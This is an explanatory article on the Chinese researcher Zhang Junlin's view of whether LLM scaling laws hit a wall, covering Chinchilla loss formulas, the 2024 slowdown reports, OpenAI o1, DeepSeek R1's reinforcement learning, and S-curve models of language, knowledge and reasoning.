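# Zhang Junlin on whether scaling laws have hit a wall

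## Scaling laws and the slowdown reports of late 2024

A scaling law for large language models is an empirical formula that relates a model's performance to its number of parameters or the data or compute used to train it. From 2020 onwards, such formulas gave AI companies a reason to build ever larger models, because companies could use them to predict the result of a bigger training run before paying for it. In November 2024, several publications reported that the newest models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were improving less than the companies had expected, and a dispute began over whether scaling had "hit a wall". Zhang Junlin (张俊林), a Chinese AI researcher, was among those who took a position.

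Zhang works at Sina Weibo, which runs the social network Weibo, and publishes on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. The byline of his essay on the rise of ChatGPT, *Paradigm Shifts in Large Language Model Research and Future Directions*, lists him as new technology R&D lead. He is also the last-listed author of two Sina Weibo technical reports on small models. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) disputes the view that strong reasoning needs ever more parameters. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that reasoning with checkable answers fits into a small model, while broad knowledge needs a large one. Zhang's one confirmed essay on scaling laws is *Looking at the Future of Scaling Laws through DeepSeek R1*, from early 2025. English readers can find its argument in *Does the New Reasoning Paradigm (Query+CoT+Answer) Support a New Scaling Law?*,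 in which Zhang's friend Li Wei (立委, 2025) relays a colleague's summary. Chinese essays on OpenAI's o1 and xAI's Grok 3 make a similar case but have no confirmed author.

### How developers train and run a language model

Pre-training is the first and longest stage. The developer splits a very large collection of text into tokens (pieces averaging about 0.8 of an English word) and trains the model to predict the next token. Training adjusts numbers inside the model called parameters. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been specifically trained to follow instructions.

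Post-training covers everything after that, including fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model produces its own answers, and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that earn a reward. In mathematics, for instance, the reward can depend just on whether the final answer is right.

After training, people use the model, a stage called inference. Each answer takes some computation, and a model can use more by writing a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning before the answer. Researchers call this computation inference-time compute, or test-time compute. Pre-training, RL and inference are thus separate scaling axes, or places to add compute. Until the autumn of 2024, "the scaling law" nearly always meant the one for pre-training.

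### What the pre-training law predicts

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early version in 2020. They found that a model's error in predicting text fell smoothly as its size and its training data grew. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the law in 2022, in a study that most people call by the name of the model that came with it, Chinchilla. Their formula is

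L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the average penalty for poor predictions of the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. A and B set the size of the penalties for having too few parameters and too little data, and the exponents a and b set how quickly those penalties shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the five constants from several hundred training runs, and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

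A second formula gives the price of a run:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that a chip performs. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct the model. For a given C, the developer has to choose between a larger model and more text. Under the Chinchilla rule, both grow in proportion, at around 20 tokens per parameter, so four times the compute trains a model twice as large on twice as much data.

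Together, the two formulas show why gains shrink even when nothing has gone wrong. Halving the penalty for too few parameters takes about 8 times as many parameters, and halving the penalty for too little data takes about 12 times as much text. Doing both multiplies the compute by roughly 90. The table shows the shrinking gains, using the Chinchilla constants and raising both parameters and data tenfold at each step.

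| Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Compute (C), FLOP | Predicted loss (L) | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10^21 | 2.184 | |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.937 | 0.25 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 1.814 | 0.12 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10^27 | 1.752 | 0.06 |

Each row uses a hundred times as much compute as the one above it and brings half as much improvement. A loss of 1.937 means the model gives the actual next token a typical probability of about 14%. Ten thousand times the compute raises that to about 17%, and the ceiling set by E is a little over 18%.

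The lower rows lie well outside the range in which anyone fitted the formula. DeepLearning.AI's *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* (2024) reports that the Chinchilla experiments used models of between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and no more than 500 billion tokens, and notes that the researchers had no theory to tell them whether the pattern would continue. The formula also predicts only loss, not how much a fall of 0.06 matters to somebody who wants a proof checked or a program written.

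### The reports and the replies

The press accounts of November 2024 relied on anonymous employees. The most specific account concerned Orion, OpenAI's next large model. According to the summary in *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, Orion had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training, but the finished model improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google staff described disappointing results for the next version of Gemini despite more data and processing power. Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus, and people at the company said the model performed worse than they had expected given its size and cost.

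Data came up repeatedly as a cause. Unused high-quality web text was getting harder to find, and synthetic text generated by other models had not filled the gap. OpenAI employees said that pre-training Orion on synthetic text had made it too similar to earlier models. All three companies were shifting effort towards fine-tuning and using more compute at inference, as OpenAI had already done with o1 in September.

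The heads of the laboratories denied that there was a problem. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote "There is no wall", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic saw no evidence that progress was levelling off, though he added that it could stop at any time. Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, disagreed. Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley* reports that he told some 350 founders and investors at a San Francisco summit that month that "we've hit a wall on pre-training". All three had a financial interest in the question. Altman and Amodei were raising money for larger training runs, and Scale AI sold the human-labelled data that post-training uses.

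Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start Safe Superintelligence, had less obvious reason to talk down pre-training, since he had done as much as anyone to promote it. In December 2024 he spoke at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and revisited a talk he had given ten years earlier. According to the transcript in *Pre training Is Dead*, the older talk had concluded that a very big data set and a very big neural network guarantee success. In 2024 he argued that chips and computing clusters keep growing but data is limited, because there is only one internet, and so pre-training in its familiar form would end.

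The remark spread widely. By March 2025, Li Wei had written in *The Three-Stage Scaling Laws Large Language Models* that the community's consensus was that the pre-training era was over. That overstates the agreement, given what Altman and Amodei were saying. In the same article, Li called Zhang one of the earliest people in China to argue that pre-training, post-training and inference have separate growth curves.

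Other replies accepted the slowdown but denied that it was a wall. Haytham ElFadeel (2024), a commentator on AI, argued that the scaling relationships had not broken, but that the best returns for the moment came from RL and other post-training, especially for reasoning and tool use. Sutskever had made a similar point to reporters in November: "Scaling the right thing matters now more than ever."

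### Three things a "wall" could mean

Much of the disagreement came from people using the word "wall" for different claims, each of which has to be judged on different evidence. Someone who says scaling has hit a wall may mean that the scaling-law formula no longer holds, that the data have run out, or that the gains no longer justify the cost.

The formula would fail if a developer trained a model of known size on a known amount of comparable text and found a loss clearly above the predicted one. The accounts of late 2024 contain no such measurement. They compare Orion with GPT-4 by general impression, which is weaker evidence than it seems because the formula itself predicts shrinking gains. Li Guojie (李国杰, 2025) writes in *DeepSeek引发的AI发展路径思考* ("Thoughts on the DeepSeek-triggered path of AI development") that parameters grew about tenfold and total compute nearly seventyfold from GPT-3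 to GPT-4. If a developer repeated that seventyfold increase in compute, with parameters and data growing together, the Chinchilla formula would predict a fall in loss roughly half as large as the previous one. Nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the increase in compute for Orion was even that large.

The detail about the first quarter of training is no more informative. The formula describes finished runs and fits unfinished ones only loosely, but under it, quadrupling the data removes only a third of the data penalty, so most of the progress in any run comes early. Orion's reported results are consistent with either a working power law or a failing one, and an outsider cannot tell which without the loss figures.

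*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure includes only text good enough to train on, and it allows for models going through the same text several times. The study projected with 80% confidence that developers would exhaust this stock between 2026 and 2032.

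The date depends heavily on how developers train their models. Many "overtrain", giving a smaller model more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Training on five times the recommended amount would exhaust the stock by 2027, and a hundred times would have exhausted it by 2025. In 2022 the same group had expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. It revised this estimate after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than curated collections of books and papers, and that a model can see its data several times without much harm.

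Taken with the press reports, these numbers suggest a more specific problem than a general shortage of text. Villalobos and colleagues give Meta's Llama 3-70B as an example of a model overtrained by a factor of ten. Ten times the baseline of 20 tokens per parameter comes to around 14 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the estimated stock. So if data held back the models of late 2024, the unused text was either hard to obtain or did little for the abilities that developers wanted. A general shortage would arise only at larger scales. The last row of the table above would take almost half the stock, and another tenfold step would need 1,400 trillion tokens, more than the top of Epoch's range.

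Running out of text would not stop progress at once, either. A developer can keep enlarging the model on a fixed body of text, and Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this could use up to 100 times more compute before the gains level off. They thought progress beyond 2030 would need new methods, and they expected some to succeed. Synthetic data was one candidate, though as of 2024 it had reliably helped only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding.

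Even if the formula holds and the training text doesn't run out, cost could still limit scaling. Each step in the table takes a hundred times as much compute and yields half the gain, so the improvement per unit of compute falls two-hundredfold. Amodei said in 2024 that the latest models cost as much as $100 million to train and that the figure could reach $100 billion within a few years. Whether a company should spend that much depends on what a slightly lower loss is worth to its customers and on what the same money would buy in RL or at inference. Cheaper chips would let companies scale further before hitting this economic wall, while a better use for the compute would give them reason to stop sooner.

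Chinese commentators mostly argued on this ground after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Li Guojie, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wrote that steady gains had required exponentially growing inputs, which no technology sustains for long (airliners and processor clocks both stopped getting faster), but he found no grounds for declaring the scaling law finished. In his R1 essay, as summarized by Li Wei, Zhang also argued that using ever more compute to extract reasoning from ordinary text is inefficient, because such text contains so little explicit reasoning, and that RL on synthetic data is the more sensible approach.

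## OpenAI o1, September 2024: why more text bought little reasoning

On 12 September 2024, two months before the slowdown reports, OpenAI released early versions of o1, a model trained with RL to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Belajar untuk menalar dengan LLM* (OpenAI, 2024), the Indonesian edition of the launch post, puts o1 among the top 500 US students on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifier for the mathematics olympiad. According to the news site Coinlive, o1 solved 83% of the problems in such a qualifier and GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous flagship, solved 13%, a bigger jump than anyone had reported for Orion.

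Zhang explained why RL could achieve what more text had not in his R1 essay of early 2025. There is no confirmed comment by him from late 2024 on the slowdown reports of that time.

### Language, knowledge and reasoning in the training text

Zhang divides what a model learns from text into language, common-sense knowledge and logical reasoning. According to the summary Li Wei relays, a model learns language first because ordinary text is full of linguistic patterns. Knowledge is sparser and takes more compute to learn, and reasoning is the sparsest.

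A model can learn grammar from almost every sentence. A particular fact appears on far fewer pages, and once a model has learned the common facts, most new pages repeat those facts. Explicit reasoning is rare because writers usually leave it out. A news report gives the conclusion, and a textbook prints the finished proof without the failed attempts that led to it.

For its first Llama models, released in 2023, Meta took 4.5% of the training tokens from code repositories, 2.5% from scientific papers and 2% from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Meta trained the largest models on 1.4 trillion tokens, so these sources supplied about 126 billion. Doubling that amount with the same mix of text would have required another 1.4 trillion tokens and twice the training compute. Adding only code, papers and technical answers would have taken an eleventh as much text.

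Developers had already drawn this conclusion before o1 came out. In 2024, Meta raised the share of mathematical and reasoning text in Llama 3's training data to about 25% and the share of code to 17%. The models of late 2024 were therefore not trained on an unfiltered sample of the web. But raising the share of reasoning text uses up its supply sooner, even if, as Epoch AI's estimate suggests, plenty of other text remains.

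Other research supports the claim that ordinary text becomes repetitive. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Language Models*, a 2025 study of more than 400 models, examines cases in which performance improves more slowly than traditional scaling laws predict. It attributes much of the shortfall to redundant data, but also cites poor allocation of training resources, which is unrelated to the text's content.

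Li is less pessimistic about ordinary text. He argues that even a simple sentence such as "cat chases mouse" involves species, predatory behaviour, movement, and who is doing what to whom. These can combine in so many ways that varied new text can keep helping a model find general patterns after the individual facts have become familiar. This would explain why models kept improving as pre-training grew from hundreds of billions of tokens to trillions. Li's point doesn't refute Zhang's argument, which is about efficiency. Ordinary text may keep teaching models some reasoning, but further gains require increasingly large amounts of it. In these accounts, neither Zhang nor Li measures how much reasoning a model gains from each additional trillion tokens.

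### How o1 could learn from its own reasoning

RL gets around the shortage because the model writes the missing steps itself. OpenAI said little about how o1 worked or what data it was trained on (Fortune China, 2024), so outsiders had to reconstruct the method. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made one of the more detailed attempts.

In *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (Interconnects, late 2024), Lambert proposes that OpenAI ran RL on many problems with checkable answers, such as math questions and programs with automatic tests. When the model fails, another language model can find the step where the reasoning went wrong and write a better continuation. Lambert calls the whole process one long synthetic data loop. He also quotes an OpenAI researcher saying that a model trained by RL on its own chains of thought can do better than one trained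 on chains that people wrote.

If Lambert is right, o1 is an example of the RL on synthetic data that Zhang recommends. The method works best where a program can check the answer, so it covers a narrower range of tasks than pre-training.

### What OpenAI's compute plots showed

OpenAI published two plots with o1. One shows accuracy on AIME rising steadily with the compute used for RL, and the other shows it rising steadily with the compute used to answer. OpenAI added that the limits on scaling this approach differ greatly from those on pre-training.

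Commentators quickly called these trends scaling laws. In September 2024 the Alibaba engineer Cao Yu (曹宇) described both as new RL scaling laws in *万字长文推演OpenAI o1 self-play RL 技术路线* ("A long derivation of OpenAI o1's self-play RL approach"). CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, wrote about a scaling law for inference similar to the one for training.

The plots do not establish a scaling law like Chinchilla's. Their horizontal axes are logarithmic, so a straight line means that each further gain of the same size takes several times as much compute as the one before. OpenAI put no numbers on these axes, so outsiders cannot calculate the exact multiple or predict the result of a larger run. The plots also cover only one exam, on which no model can score above 100%.

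Lambert points out that OpenAI could have made the inference plot without controlling how long the model thought. A researcher could collect many answers to each problem, group them by length and plot each group's average score. Such a plot would show that longer answers were more often right, but not that a model does better when made to think longer.

According to Li Wei, Zhang observed that RL and inference had each been recognized since o1 as having its own scaling law. But when Li remarked to him in early 2025 that inference did not seem scalable because nobody could control how much compute a model spent on an answer, Zhang agreed that this was "currently the case".

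Some models came to let users adjust how much compute goes into reasoning. In December 2024, OpenAI began letting developers set o1's reasoning effort to low, medium or high, and in February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an adjustable budget of thinking tokens. Users can also use more compute by asking the same question repeatedly. On AIME, o1 scored 74% with a single answer, 83% when the most common of 64 answers was taken, and 93% when a trained scoring function chose among 1,000 answers. Extra inference compute improved accuracy, but it took a thousand times as many answers to gain 19 percentage points.

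### Did o1 search like AlphaGo?

Many early readers of the o1 announcement assumed that the model worked like AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016. AlphaGo had one neural network to propose moves and another to estimate the chance of winning from a given position. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search used both networks to explore many possible continuations before the program chose a move.

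Reverse-o1, by an author whose identity is unconfirmed, was one detailed version of this idea for o1. According to a summary in *Decoding OpenAI o1*, by Baobao Algorithm Notes, the design treats reasoning steps like moves in a game. One part of the model chooses the next kind of step, such as breaking the problem down or checking a result. Another estimates how likely the reasoning so far is to end in a correct answer, and tree search compares alternatives. The evidence for this design was indirect: OpenAI's prices, its safety documentation for o1 and the analogy with DeepMind's game-playing programs.

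Lambert also believed at first that o1 searched while answering, as he wrote in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*. By December he thought that o1 wrote a single long chain of thought and that all the exploration happened during RL. He doubted that a language model could reliably produce one reasoning step at a time, branch off and have each branch checked. He had also seen phrases such as "wait, let me check that" appear several times in a chain of thought when he and his colleagues ran RL for unusually long on Tülu 3, an openly published model. They had rewarded only final outcomes, so a model could evidently learn to check its own work without a search procedure.

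### What DeepSeek's experiment can settle

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the method behind its reasoning model R1. In the most informative experiment, R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied RL to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on examples of reasoning. Simple rules set the reward. A program checked whether a mathematical answer was correct or whether code passed its tests, and the model received a little extra reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

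For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and the training procedure compared each answer with the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A_i determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that answer. Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each of the rarer right answers gets about +1.73, a stronger push than the −0.58 or so that each wrong answer gets.

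R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, according to the revised paper in *Nature* in September 2025. (The January version gave a final score of 71.0%.) Taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model's chains of thought also grew much longer, although the researchers had not rewarded length.

The base model had finished pre-training before the RL began, so additional web text cannot account for the improvement. This is good evidence for Zhang's view that RL is an efficient way to improve reasoning. However, DeepSeek did not test how much the model would have improved if the same compute had been used for further pre-training, so the two methods were not directly compared.

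The formula also shows why pre-training still matters. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong and earn the same reward, every A_i is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. During RL, the model can therefore only learn from problems it already solves sometimes. Before RL, DeepSeek had pre-trained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens with an increased share of mathematics and code. According to the *Nature* paper, some of the web pages in that data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have indirectly learned some of their reasoning.

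DeepSeek also tried tree search, without success. The researchers had the model divide its reasoning into marked steps, searched over those steps with the help of a value model (a network that scores partial solutions), and trained both models on the results. The possible continuations of a text multiply far faster than the moves in a chess game, so the team capped the number of branches, but the model then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also relied on the value model to judge individual steps, and it was hard to train one that did this well. The team concluded that tree search could help a model at inference, but that using it for repeated self-improvement remained a major challenge.

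So a developer can reach roughly o1's level on AIME without tree search. One team's failure with tree search doesn't prove that it cannot work for language, and it is even weaker evidence about what OpenAI did. A reader of Lambert's article suggested that OpenAI could have searched during training, rewritten the results as single chains of thought and taught the model to imitate them, which would be hard to detect from outside. Mark Chen, a head of research at OpenAI, wrote after R1's release that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. His remark makes it more likely that o1 used a method like R1's, but he did not say which ideas he meant.

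Li contrasts R1 with AlphaGo, arguing that R1's "slow thinking" is a habit fixed in training and involves no real exploration of alternatives. R1 does produce a single sequence of tokens, but within that sequence it can abandon one approach and try another, which is a limited form of search.

### Passing reasoning on to other models

Once a model can write good chains of thought, a developer can use them to train other models. The essayist Gwern, quoted by Willison (2025), thought this was much of the point of o1. Whenever o1 solves a problem, OpenAI can remove the dead ends from its reasoning and train the next model on the clean version.

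Researchers outside OpenAI were already doing something similar. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned another model on answers collected through o1's paid interface, a technique known as distillation. A few tens of thousands of examples were enough for their model to beat o1-preview on AIME. They warned that many groups were using the technique without disclosing it, which made it hard to tell who had originally discovered how to produce such reasoning.

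DeepSeek compared distillation with RL on the same small model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen. It scored 47.0% on AIME after large-scale RL and 72.6% after fine-tuning on the output of R1, which itself scored 79.8%. For a small model, learning from a stronger one worked much better than RL alone, as Zhang's case for synthetic data would suggest.

Reasoning and knowledge are probably less separable in practice than these results might suggest. The Reverse-o1 design, as Baobao Algorithm Notes summarizes it, would separate them fully: a compact model would handle language, an RL-trained core would reason, and an external database would supply the facts. But DeepSeek's paper, in the version that Chiao translated into Chinese, reports that R1 did better than DeepSeek-V3 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and that o1 likewise did better than GPT-4o. R1 and V3 share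 a base model, so R1's advantage did not come from pre-training on more text. Some of it may come from the factual questions in R1's fine-tuning data, and some from the chain of thought, which gives a model room to recall related facts and check its answer against them.

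## DeepSeek R1, early 2025: growth as a series of S-curves

In his essay on R1, which was out by mid-February 2025, Zhang argued that AI progress can only follow S-curves, according to a summary by a Professor Bai that Li Wei relays. He reasoned that physical laws rule out unlimited growth, however many resources are added, so returns always diminish eventually. He distinguished three abilities, language, common-sense knowledge and logical reasoning, and said that each follows its own S-curve, in that order.

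Pre-training, RL and inference also get separate curves, and Li compares these stages to a relay race. As pre-training levels off, a developer can invest in RL next, and overall progress may look continuous even though each curve flattens.

The ability curves share one horizontal axis, because language, knowledge and reasoning all improve as a developer spends more on pre-training. The stage curves, however, have separate axes, and the RL curve is measured against spending on RL. A developer could therefore start on it long before pre-training levels off.

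### A formula for the curves

Architect, in *Can S‑Curve Theory Explain the Limits of Large‑Model Scaling Laws?*, makes an argument that matches these points closely and adds formulas. The article is a digest of another text and does not name Zhang, so it is unconfirmed that the formulas are his. The central one is the logistic function:

P = Pmax / (1 + e^(−K(x − x0)))

P is the score on some ability and Pmax is its ceiling. The midpoint x0 is where the score reaches half the ceiling, and K sets the steepness. If x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, each step along the axis means ten times as much compute. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling then takes 4.4/K steps, which is a 29-fold increase in compute when K = 3 and about a 300,000-fold increase when K = 0.8.

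The article explains the differences in steepness by ability density, the share of training tokens that carry a signal for a given ability:

D_A = (tokens with a signal for ability A) / (all training tokens)

The hypothesis is that denser data make a steeper curve. Language has the highest density and the largest K, while reasoning has the lowest density and the smallest K. To steepen the curve for reasoning, a developer can raise the share of code, mathematics and scientific problems in the training text, as Meta did for Llama 3. The developer can also save much of this material for annealing, the last part of pre-training, when the adjustments to the parameters get smaller. According to the article, this temporarily raises K for reasoning and brings a sharp gain at the end.

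### An invented example

The values in this table are invented. Each ability has a ceiling of 100 points, and x is the base-10 logarithm of compute in FLOP.

| Ability | K | x0 | Gain from x = 22 to 23 | Gain from x = 24 to 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 21 | 4.5 (95.3 to 99.8) | 0.01 (99.99 to 100.00) |
| Knowledge | 1.5 | 23 | 31.8 (18.2 to 50.0) | 13.5 (81.8 to 95.3) |
| Reasoning | 0.8 | 26 | 4.4 (3.9 to 8.3) | 14.2 (16.8 to 31.0) |
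| All three | | | 40.7 | 27.7 |

For reasoning at x = 22, the exponent is −0.8 × (22 − 26) = 3.2. Since e^3.2 is about 24.5, the score is 100/25.5, or 3.9.

Both columns show a tenfold increase in compute. The total gain is about a third smaller in the second column, but reasoning improves three times as much as in the first. People comparing the same two models would report a slowdown if they mostly tested factual knowledge and an acceleration if they tested proofs.

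### Where the formulas need repair

Architect writes that the sum of several sigmoids (S-curves) is a sigmoid with a larger range. For logistic curves, this is exactly true only if they share K and x0. In the example, the total rises at a rate of 83 points per tenfold increase in compute at x = 21, slows to 38 shortly after x = 22, and speeds up to 44 around x = 23. The total is therefore not an S-curve, which would speed up only once before slowing down.

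If the curves are steeper and their midpoints further apart, the total rises in steps. Suppose there are two abilities, both with K = 3, and their midpoints are at 21 and 26. The total is 95 at x = 22, 100 at x = 24 and 150 at x = 26. Going from x = 23 to x = 24 takes ten times the compute and adds only half a point. A company at that stage would have good reason to think it had hit a wall, and its test scores would show almost no sign of the coming rise. Progress looks continuous only if each new curve starts rising before the last one has flattened, and the formula doesn't guarantee that.

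The link between density and steepness has a more serious problem. In the example, the reasoning score at x = 24 is 16.8. If a developer adds reasoning data and K doubles to 1.6 while the midpoint stays at 26, the score falls to 3.9. At x = 27, above the midpoint, the same change raises the score from 69.0 to 83.2. Adding reasoning data would therefore lower the score of every model below the midpoint, which makes no sense, so higher density must also move the midpoint left.

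This may be a gap in the digest rather than in Zhang's essay. According to Bai's summary, sparser knowledge requires more compute, which is a claim about a curve's position along the axis, but the digest mentions only K.

Under the simplifying assumption that reasoning ability depends only on how many reasoning tokens a model was trained on, doubling their density has the same effect as doubling the whole training text at the old density. Under the Chinchilla rule, twice the text goes with four times the compute, so the midpoint would move left by log10(4), or about 0.6, from 26 to 25.4. K would not change, and the score at x = 24 would rise from 16.8 to 24.6.

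The density formula can't describe the second remedy either, because it counts tokens over the whole run and ignores their order. A run of 10 trillion tokens with 500 billion reasoning tokens has a density of 5%. Moving 300 billion of those reasoning tokens into the last trillion tokens raises the density there to 30%, but D_A for the run is still 5%. Explaining why late placement helps requires some reason why a model retains recent material better.

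### Rare tasks and model size

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) provides such a reason and the most direct test of whether density matters. The researchers trained language models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted examples of two artificial tasks into this text, a comparison and a modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock). Each example was a sequence of three tokens, and the researchers kept half of the 10,000 possible examples for testing. They varied how often the examples appeared, from roughly a thousand in every batch of training text to one in every ten batches (about 42 million tokens).

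The models learned the more frequent tasks first, as Zhang's account predicts. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. On the comparison task, they also did well on examples they had never seen, so they had not just memorized the answers.

Interference between tasks seems to be the cause. When a small model sees a rare example, it adjusts its parameters, but common text then changes the same parameters before the next rare example arrives. A larger model has room for both. In one experiment, the researchers inserted N examples every N batches, with N from 1 to 100, which kept the overall frequency constant. Longer gaps led to worse learning, so density averaged over a whole run is an incomplete measure. The result also suggests why placing examples late in training could help, since less ordinary text follows to overwrite what the model has learned. Huang and colleagues did not test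 that.

Their theory also bears on whether density changes the steepness or the midpoint. In a simplified model with room for N features, training keeps the N features with the highest utility, defined as

u = π × λ

where π is how often a task appears and λ is how much of the task a feature explains. A rare feature gets a lasting place once its utility is at least as high as that of the weakest common feature the model would otherwise keep. If the utility of common features falls with the square of their rank, making a task four times as frequent halves the model size needed to learn it. Frequency thus determines when the model learns something, which corresponds to the midpoint.

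The same theory helps reconcile S-curves with the smooth Chinchilla formula. If a feature's utility falls with the square of its rank, the loss that remains after the model learns the first N features is roughly proportional to 1/N. The model learns each feature in a step, but thousands of small steps add up to a power law with no visible S. On this view, Zhang's three abilities are broad groups of many smaller ones, and a developer can infer little from the smooth overall loss about which ability is about to improve.

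In one respect the results are less favourable to the S-curve account. Huang and colleagues argue that a small model may never learn some rare tasks, even with unlimited training data. The ceiling Pmax would then depend on the number of parameters, and total compute would be too crude a measure for the horizontal axis, since a developer can use the same compute to train a small model on more text or a large one on less. They suggest that making a task more frequent, which is Zhang's first remedy, might take fewer resources than making the model larger, but they did not compare the two. Three-token puzzles are also very different from mathematical proofs, and the largest model had only 4 billion parameters.

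### S-curves in benchmark scores

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from full-sized models in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. (The first author is Hanlin Zhang of Harvard University, not Zhang Junlin.) They gathered scores on six benchmarks for about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of post-trained models exceed, and they fitted a sigmoid to this upper boundary.

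To test the fit, they drew the boundary from one period's models and checked it against the next period's. If it still held, 98% of the newer models would fall below it. The sigmoid missed that target by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for a more flexible curve and 3.6 for a constant score that ignored compute. But a good sigmoid fit is weak evidence for a natural limit on ability. No model can score above 100% on a test, so any curve that tracks the scores far enough has to flatten.

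Base models already score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, a test that relies heavily on knowledge, but they fall well below it on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, so post-training adds much more there. This agrees with Zhang Junlin's view that ordinary pre-training text leaves reasoning underdeveloped and that later stages can make up for it.

The boundary for mathematics also kept rising each period, while four of the other five benchmarks stayed within about 2 percentage points of their targets. In a separate fit for models with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Small models therefore approached the ceiling on reasoning before knowledge, the opposite of what should have happened if reasoning needed more scale simply because it came later on a fixed series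 of curves. Better data and post-training can apparently move the reasoning curve a long way, whereas broad knowledge still depends on size.

A small model can still take a lot of compute to train, though. By the formula C = 6ND, training a model with 13 billion parameters on 12.8 trillion tokens uses 10^24 FLOP. Some of the gain in mathematics may come from longer training.

Hanlin Zhang and colleagues also looked for separate abilities behind the six benchmarks, using a statistical method that combines correlated scores into a few underlying factors. Three factors accounted for about 95% of the variation between models, but only the first rose clearly with compute. Three distinct ability curves would more naturally produce several factors that rise at different points. This is a loose test, because none of the six benchmarks isolates plain language ability, which Zhang Junlin says had levelled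 off long before.

### S-curves in reinforcement learning

For RL there is a direct fit to individual training runs. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues tested each model every 100 training steps on 1,000 problems they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They used the formula

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

where R is the average success rate, R0 is the starting rate and A is the ceiling. C is the RL compute, Cmid is the amount at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how quickly the gain arrives. Written in terms of log10(C), this is the same logistic curve as before, with K = 2.3B and a starting level added. The researchers chose it because it proved more stable than a power law. Most of their fits leave out the first 1,500 or so hours of chip time, so they test the levelling-off better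 than the slow start.

Separating A from B shows whether a training method raises a model's ceiling or only brings the model to the same ceiling sooner. The two effects can look alike early in a run. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), which covers this work in a later edition, the study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, and model size mattered most. A large mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, overtook an 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth of the RL compute. The pre-training and RL curves are therefore not independent, and a developer who stops investing in the base model may also lower what RL can achieve.

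*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) questions how much the sigmoid adds in practice. The plateau usually appears only late in training, at amounts of compute that most RL runs never reach. Before that, a straight line on a logarithmic axis fits about as well:

R = R0 + B_lin × log(C/Cref)

Here Cref is a reference amount of compute and B_lin is the slope. Both formulas explained more than 99% of the variation on average over the range of compute used for fitting. They also predicted mathematics results well up to twice that compute, but were less reliable on coding and planning. Success rates cannot exceed 100%, so the straight line must eventually bend, but data from before the plateau cannot show where.

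### Predicting when a curve will flatten

Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) raises this difficulty as a general objection. It accepts that every exponential trend must eventually flatten, but denies that this lets anyone predict when. United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, and the rates kept falling. Energy forecasters made a similar mistake with the growth of solar power. In early 2026 a team from Wharton, a business school, fitted curves to measurements of AI capability by the research organization METR and predicted a slowdown, but the next model released did not fit the prediction.

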